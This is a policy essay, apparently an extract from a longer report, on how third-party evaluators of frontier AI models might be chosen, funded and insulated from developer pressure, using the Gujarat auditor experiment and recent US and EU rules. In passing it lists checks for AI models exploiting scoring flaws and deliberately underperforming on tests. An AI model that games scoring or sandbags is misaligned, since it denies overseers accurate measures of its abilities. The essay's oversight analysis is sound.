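The recent guidance on AI evaluation is closer to the testing Standards than to Ofqual's rules, but the companies whose models are evaluated wrote much of it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes three roles for outside assessors: checking a developer's own work, testing its models with different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. It recommends rigorous methods, relevant expertise, secure handling of information and access limited to "the minimum information necessary".

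The Forum says it mainly describes its members' practices "rather than prescribed standards", which did not yet exist. It lists independence of judgement as a mark of a good assessment but has no rules on conflicts of interest or on who may publish the results. It leaves the question of funding to later work. It also allows a developer's own employees to carry out some open-ended tests if they are sufficiently independent of the team that did the original tests. Tests by employees may produce useful findings, but they aren't third-party evaluation.

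OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, is much more specific about what an evaluation report should contain:

- the claim under test, such as what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards work, or how it compares with another model
- the tasks and the exact system that the evaluator tested
- the budget, including time, tokens and repeated attempts
- the methods used to get the best performance from the model
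- checks for contamination, faulty tasks, refusals, exploited scoring flaws and deliberate underperformance

An evaluator that followed this list would meet most of Standard 1.10 and exceed it in some respects. But the playbook doesn't address who pays the evaluator, what ties the evaluator has to the developer, or whether the developer can block its report. OpenAI also leaves open how outsiders should test a model's tendency to misbehave, as opposed to its capabilities. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, addresses some of the missing questions about independence.

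OpenAI asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to include at least one run with Codex, its coding tool. This is sensible because many users will work with the model that way, and a poor harness can hide a dangerous ability. But if evaluators used only OpenAI's preferred set-up, they might miss abilities that appear with other tools.

Government guidance is at an earlier stage. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had drafted a four-stage method for organisations to design their own AI evaluations, and was taking comments until October. Customised tests suit organisations with different needs, but they make an enforcer's job harder because two evaluators can follow the same method and produce results that aren't comparable.

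### Whether developers act on what evaluators find

The Forum's report and OpenAI's playbook focus on how to carry out an evaluation. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked at what happens after one. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings.

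Most of those findings were not warnings that a developer could be expected to answer. Casper and colleagues narrowed them down in steps:

| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about a named model or developer that might be a safety hazard by developers' own published frameworks | 211 |
| Those that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
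| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response | 154 |

Only 25 of the 179 significant-risk findings (14 per cent) had a qualifying response. A response qualified only if the company took a specific step in proportion to the risk, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and publicly documented that step with an explicit link to the finding. The other 154 findings could therefore include faults that companies fixed promptly but did not disclose.

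The same figure could come from very different behaviour. Suppose developers fix 80 per cent of the faults, publish 35 per cent of those fixes, and credit the outside finding in half of the cases they publish. The share with a qualifying response is then

0.80 × 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.14

The result would be the same if developers fixed only 14 per cent of the faults but always published the fix and credited the evaluator. Casper and colleagues limit their conclusion to the lack of public evidence.

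Developers can have good reasons for silence. Details of a new safeguard may help attackers bypass it, and a lawyer may advise against admitting that a product was unsafe. A developer may also have already known about the fault, or have fixed it by replacing the model. Developers had less than four months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study came out. But the study covers only published reports. If developers prevented the publication of some harsh findings and then ignored them, their actual record could be worse than the study shows.

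Governments did not provide the missing enforcement. Casper and colleagues found documented effects on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

Secret fixes may protect users as well as public ones do, but outsiders cannot tell from them whether a developer is careful or negligent. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing faults and verifying the repairs. For instance, a rule could give developers 90 days to say whether they have fixed a fault, dispute it or accept the risk. A developer could keep the details of a sensitive repair confidential and still publish the date the evaluator confirmed it worked.

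## Ways to appoint and pay evaluators

Chilean car inspectors became lenient once drivers could choose between them, but drivers paid for the inspection both before and after that change. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed both who chose the examiner and who paid, and it is the strongest evidence that such changes can make examiners more honest.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

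Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney gases. The rules included strong safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

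Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try another system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of the factories, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), when the average price under the old system was about 24,000.
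- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. These repeats are called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers had raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment did not test a levy on factories.

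Near the end of the second year, they also back-checked factories under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Readings of airborne particles just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Readings of airborne particles just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

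False reporting fell by about 80 per cent. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

Factories responded by polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator reserved its penalties mostly for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed factories' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. AI developers publicly responded to only 14 per cent of the significant-risk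 findings that Casper and colleagues counted, so better evaluators alone may change little.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They have weaker evidence about two of the changes. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, and auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate even at factories under the old system.

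The changes also depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe, and a reputation for leniency would still win clients if auditors were not assigned. The experiment therefore does not directly support a reform that copies only the central pool. It also lasted only two years, and auditors and back-checkers might start to collude over a longer period.

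Some AI evaluations are even easier for a second team to check than a factory's emissions. Emissions change from day to day, but if the developer keeps a copy of the tested model, the second team can run the same tests on exactly the same system. Interviews with engineers and judgements that a company's monitoring is inadequate are much harder to repeat.

Back-checks also deter less when each examiner does little work. An auditor who falsifies results at ten factories, each with a 20 per cent chance of a back-check, has a chance of facing at least one of

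1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If one in five evaluations is repeated at random, an AI evaluator that softens two reports a year has only a 36 per cent chance of having at least one of them checked. Raising that chance to 89 per cent would mean repeating about two in every three evaluations. This would be expensive, but there are few frontier developers, so the total number of evaluations would still be small.

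### A pooled fund or a levy

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each developer would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels cited in the paper, this comes to between $10 million and $50 million per company, roughly what a large listed company pays its financial auditor. The nearest existing example is the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which an outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, initially managed.

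The main advantage is that an evaluator would no longer lose income by displeasing a developer it tested. The budget would also grow with the industry.

The proposal's weakness is that developers would join voluntarily. If five developers contribute equally and any of them can leave, the fund's managers are in the same position as an evaluator with five clients. With the figures used earlier, the managers would have a reason to prefer lenient evaluators unless the chance of exposure was above 6 per cent. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding, which could let developers shape the rules. A levy required by law would solve the first problem by preventing developers from leaving, but they could still lobby for a lower rate.

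Capital spending is also a poor basis for a levy, because a developer that rents its computing from a cloud company may own few data centres and would pay little. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses a better measure to decide which companies it covers. This measure counts all spending on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, however the company records it in its accounts. The bill's strictest rules apply to developers that spend at least $10 billion over three years, and 0.05 per cent of that would be $5 million. The bill would charge developers fees to cover the cost of a federal register, but not to pay evaluators.

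### Assignment by a regulator or by lottery

If someone other than the developer assigns the evaluator, a reputation for leniency no longer brings in work. With a lottery, the developer also can't tell in advance which evaluator to befriend. A regulator can match evaluators to developers better than a lottery can, but it could also assign lenient evaluators to companies the government likes and harsh ones to companies it dislikes.

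The regulator can combine these aims by deciding which evaluators are qualified for each job and then drawing lots among them. This works well if many evaluators are qualified. In Gujarat, more auditors applied than the experiment needed, and most could measure the waste water of any textile factory. AI evaluators are more specialised, so fewer may be qualified for each job.

A hypothetical market has five developers, A to E, and six evaluators. Every year, a pooled fund pays for three assessments of each developer, one each on biological risks, hacking and how the developer monitors its AI agents. The biological and hacking tests at A and B use classified material, so the evaluators that run them need a security clearance.

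| Evaluator | Speciality | Clearance | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring | No | Sells software to A |
| 2 | Monitoring | Yes | Its lead evaluator left B last year |
| 3 | Biological risks | Yes | None |
| 4 | Biological risks | No | None |
| 5 | Hacking | Yes | Sells joint products with A and with C |
| 6 | Hacking | No | D owns part of it |

Six evaluators and 15 assessments make 90 possible pairings. Only two evaluators can do each kind of work, which reduces the number to 30. The clearance rule removes four more and conflicts of interest another five, leaving 21.

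| Developer | Monitoring | Biological risks | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | Nobody |
| B | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 6 |
| D | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 |
| E | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |

The fund can draw lots for only seven of the 15 assessments, because seven others have a single qualified evaluator and nobody can test A for hacking. Limited capacity would reduce the choice further. If each evaluator can do three assessments a year, evaluator 3 has to do two for A and B and can take only one more.

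Assignment would still help where there is only one candidate. Developer B knows that evaluator 3 will test it for biological risks every year, but it can't switch to a more lenient evaluator or stop paying. B can still offer evaluator 3 favours or jobs well in advance, which a lottery would make harder. The shortage of evaluators affects back-checks more, because they need a second qualified evaluator, and only the seven assessments with two candidates have one.

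Two fairly cheap changes would give every assessment at least one candidate and let the fund draw lots for nine of the 15. If the government gave evaluator 6 a clearance, somebody could test A for hacking, and B would have two candidates for that test. If evaluator 2 kept its former B employee off the work at B, both monitoring specialists could assess B.

The fund would also have to guard against conflicts of interest that developers create on purpose. If a conflict disqualifies an evaluator, a developer could get rid of a strict evaluator by placing a large order for that evaluator's software. The fund could prevent this by requiring evaluators to refuse other business from every developer in the scheme, though some evaluators would then lose income they need.

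### Mandatory rotation

Rotation limits how long an evaluator can work for the same developer. British listed companies must put their audit out to tender at least every 10 years and change auditors at least every 20. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation when Congress was considering the 2002 audit reform, but Congress did not adopt it.

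Under mandatory rotation, an evaluator in its last permitted year with a developer has no future fees from that developer to protect. It also knows that a successor will soon examine the same systems and may find what it left out. If the successor publishes its findings, they provide a delayed check on the earlier evaluation.

Rotation doesn't stop a developer from choosing a lenient successor, and an evaluator leaving one developer will want to impress the next. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, and 29 per cent of readings were still false. Rotation also wastes knowledge, since a new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where this learning takes a lot of work, and the same reasoning applies to embedded assessments. In the invented market, C could alternate between evaluators 1 and 2 for monitoring, but it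 would have no replacement for evaluator 6 on hacking. Rotating staff within an evaluator is easier, but it doesn't change where the organisation's income comes from.

### Government institutes

A government institute such as the UK's AI Security Institute or America's CAISI doesn't need developers' fees, and its staff can get security clearances more easily than most private evaluators. It would be the obvious choice to test developer A's models for hacking capabilities. In 2025, the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would go further. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require the most powerful developers to submit their models for testing before selling them.

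There is also an economic case for public money. Esposito and Zhang (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a private test maker pays the whole cost of a good test but captures only part of the benefit. Governments, customers and rival researchers all learn from a published score without paying for it, so the test maker stops investing too early.

Suppose that spending I million dollars on a test brings society a benefit of 8√I million dollars. Society gains most when one more dollar of spending brings exactly one more dollar of benefit:

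4/√I = 1, so I = 16

A test maker that captures a quarter of the benefit makes the same calculation with a quarter of the return:

1/√I = 1, so I = 1

In Esposito and Zhang's model, a test maker captures only part of a test's benefit, so it spends $1 million when $16 million would be best. The cost of a test also rises as AI improves, because only questions near the limit of what models can do still distinguish between them, and few experts can write those. The conclusion that private spending is too low follows directly from the assumption that the test maker captures only part of the benefit, so the model doesn't measure the size of the actual shortfall. The model also supports public funding of tests, which a government could provide without employing the evaluators.

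A government institute's main weakness is that it answers to politicians. A government that wants its country's developers to beat foreign rivals may not welcome a report that would delay them. It can cut the institute's budget, replace its leaders or keep its findings secret. The institute also has to compete with developers for staff while paying civil service salaries, and public funding doesn't guarantee it access to their models.

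### Insurers, customers and donors

Koivula and Tlaie give an old example of inspection that grew out of insurance. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed a man, more than 20 business owners set up an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the organisations known as TÜV, which now inspect cars and medical devices. An insurer wants accurate inspections because it has to pay if a boiler explodes. Insurers could likewise offer AI developers lower premiums for passing a credible evaluation.

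This works only for losses that the insurer would have to cover. If a policy pays up to $1 billion, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that would cost at least that much, the expected payout is $10 million a year. An evaluation that halves the risk saves the insurer $5 million a year, so it might spend $2 million on one. If the accident would do $100 billion of damage, the same evaluation saves society $500 million a year, but the insurer still saves only $5 million. Insurers would therefore pay too little for tests of the worst dangers. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks could be global, unlike car accidents, and that developers need clear legal liability before they have much reason to buy insurance.

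Customers already pay for some evaluations, for example through subscriptions to Artificial Analysis. An evaluator funded by subscriptions loses money if its readers stop trusting it. Duflo and colleagues cite research on credit ratings that compared an agency paid by investors with one paid by the companies it rated. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, as one would expect if fees influenced its ratings. But subscribers share reports with people who haven't paid, and like other customers they have little reason to pay for tests of dangers to the wider public.

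Donors will pay for that kind of work, so METR and Transluce can examine dangers that no customer would pay them to study and publish results that no client would have ordered. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. An endowment could make the funding more predictable. A $500 million gift earning 4 per cent would provide $20 million a year, and the evaluator would never need to ask the donor for a renewal. However, it would still need developers to give it access.

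### Licensed private verifiers

Under a licensing system, private evaluators compete for clients but need the government's permission to operate. The FRONTIER Act would create such a system for AI. A new under secretary in the Department of Commerce would license "independent verification organizations", and each of the largest developers would have to retain one. An earlier draft gave CAISI the licensing role, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

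The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate, including those for models used only internally. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back a harsh one. The developer would have to give the verifier access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing.

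Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for this model, defends it as "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Verifiers would be accountable through their licences, which the government would have to revoke if models they had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report faults. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

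The threat of losing a licence deters evaluators from being lenient only if they are likely to be caught. Suppose an overlooked fault has a 2 per cent chance of causing a visible accident and would otherwise go unnoticed. The chance of being caught is then 2 per cent, below the 6 per cent needed to deter an evaluator with five equal clients in the earlier calculation. The risk of losing a licence did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, or Chile's inspection firms once they had rivals.

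The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, one claim could bankrupt a small evaluator, and few might apply for a licence. But the protection removes a penalty for carelessness and makes the licence even more important.

### Who selects, pays and dismisses under the laws and bills

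Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). They must therefore find an evaluator themselves.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the first American state to require yearly third-party audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. New York had passed a similar requirement but removed it after months of negotiation, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Illinois audits start in January 2028. The developer hires the auditor, according to *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which the law firm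 McDermott wrote before the governor signed the bill. Neither may have a financial interest in the other apart from the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result.

The audit checks whether a developer follows the law and its own published safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted version.

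The FRONTIER Act would require both a similar compliance audit and the licensed verifier, which would judge whether the framework itself was good enough. Six sponsors from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan had listed no vote by September.

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and examine developers periodically, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings. Evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent danger to the department. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines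 its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| Law or bill | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developer | Developer, unless the evaluator has other funding | Developer, in practice | In use for developers that sign it |
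| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Developer, in practice | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Developer, by implication | Developer; the government can also revoke the licence | In committee when last recorded |
| Anthropic's draft | Probably the developer, from registered evaluators | Developer may pay | Not reported | Unintroduced draft that Anthropic planned to revise in October |

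All four therefore seem to let the developer choose its evaluator, which is the part of the old Gujarat system that the experiment replaced. Under the bans on fees that depend on the result, an evaluator can still hope for repeat business. Mandatory audits do remove one danger of the voluntary system, since a developer that dislikes its evaluator has to hire another instead of going without one.

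The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the experiment because it would let the government order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings, much like a back-check. But the bill doesn't require a different verifier to do the extra assessment, and a verifier that checks its own work is unlikely to find much wrong. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence to the bill, and could also let the Department of Commerce assign verifiers and pay them from a levy.

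If Congress won't go that far, it could at least make verifiers harder to dismiss. A verifier might expect to earn $2 million a year in profit from a developer for the next five years. If the developer can replace it immediately, and a harsh report has the same 30 per cent chance as before of leading to its replacement, the report's expected cost to the verifier is $3 million. If the law guarantees the verifier's position for the first three years, only the last two years of profit are at risk, and the expected cost falls to $1.2 million. The government would need the power to end the contract early for bad work, or the guarantee would protect careless verifiers as well as strict ones.
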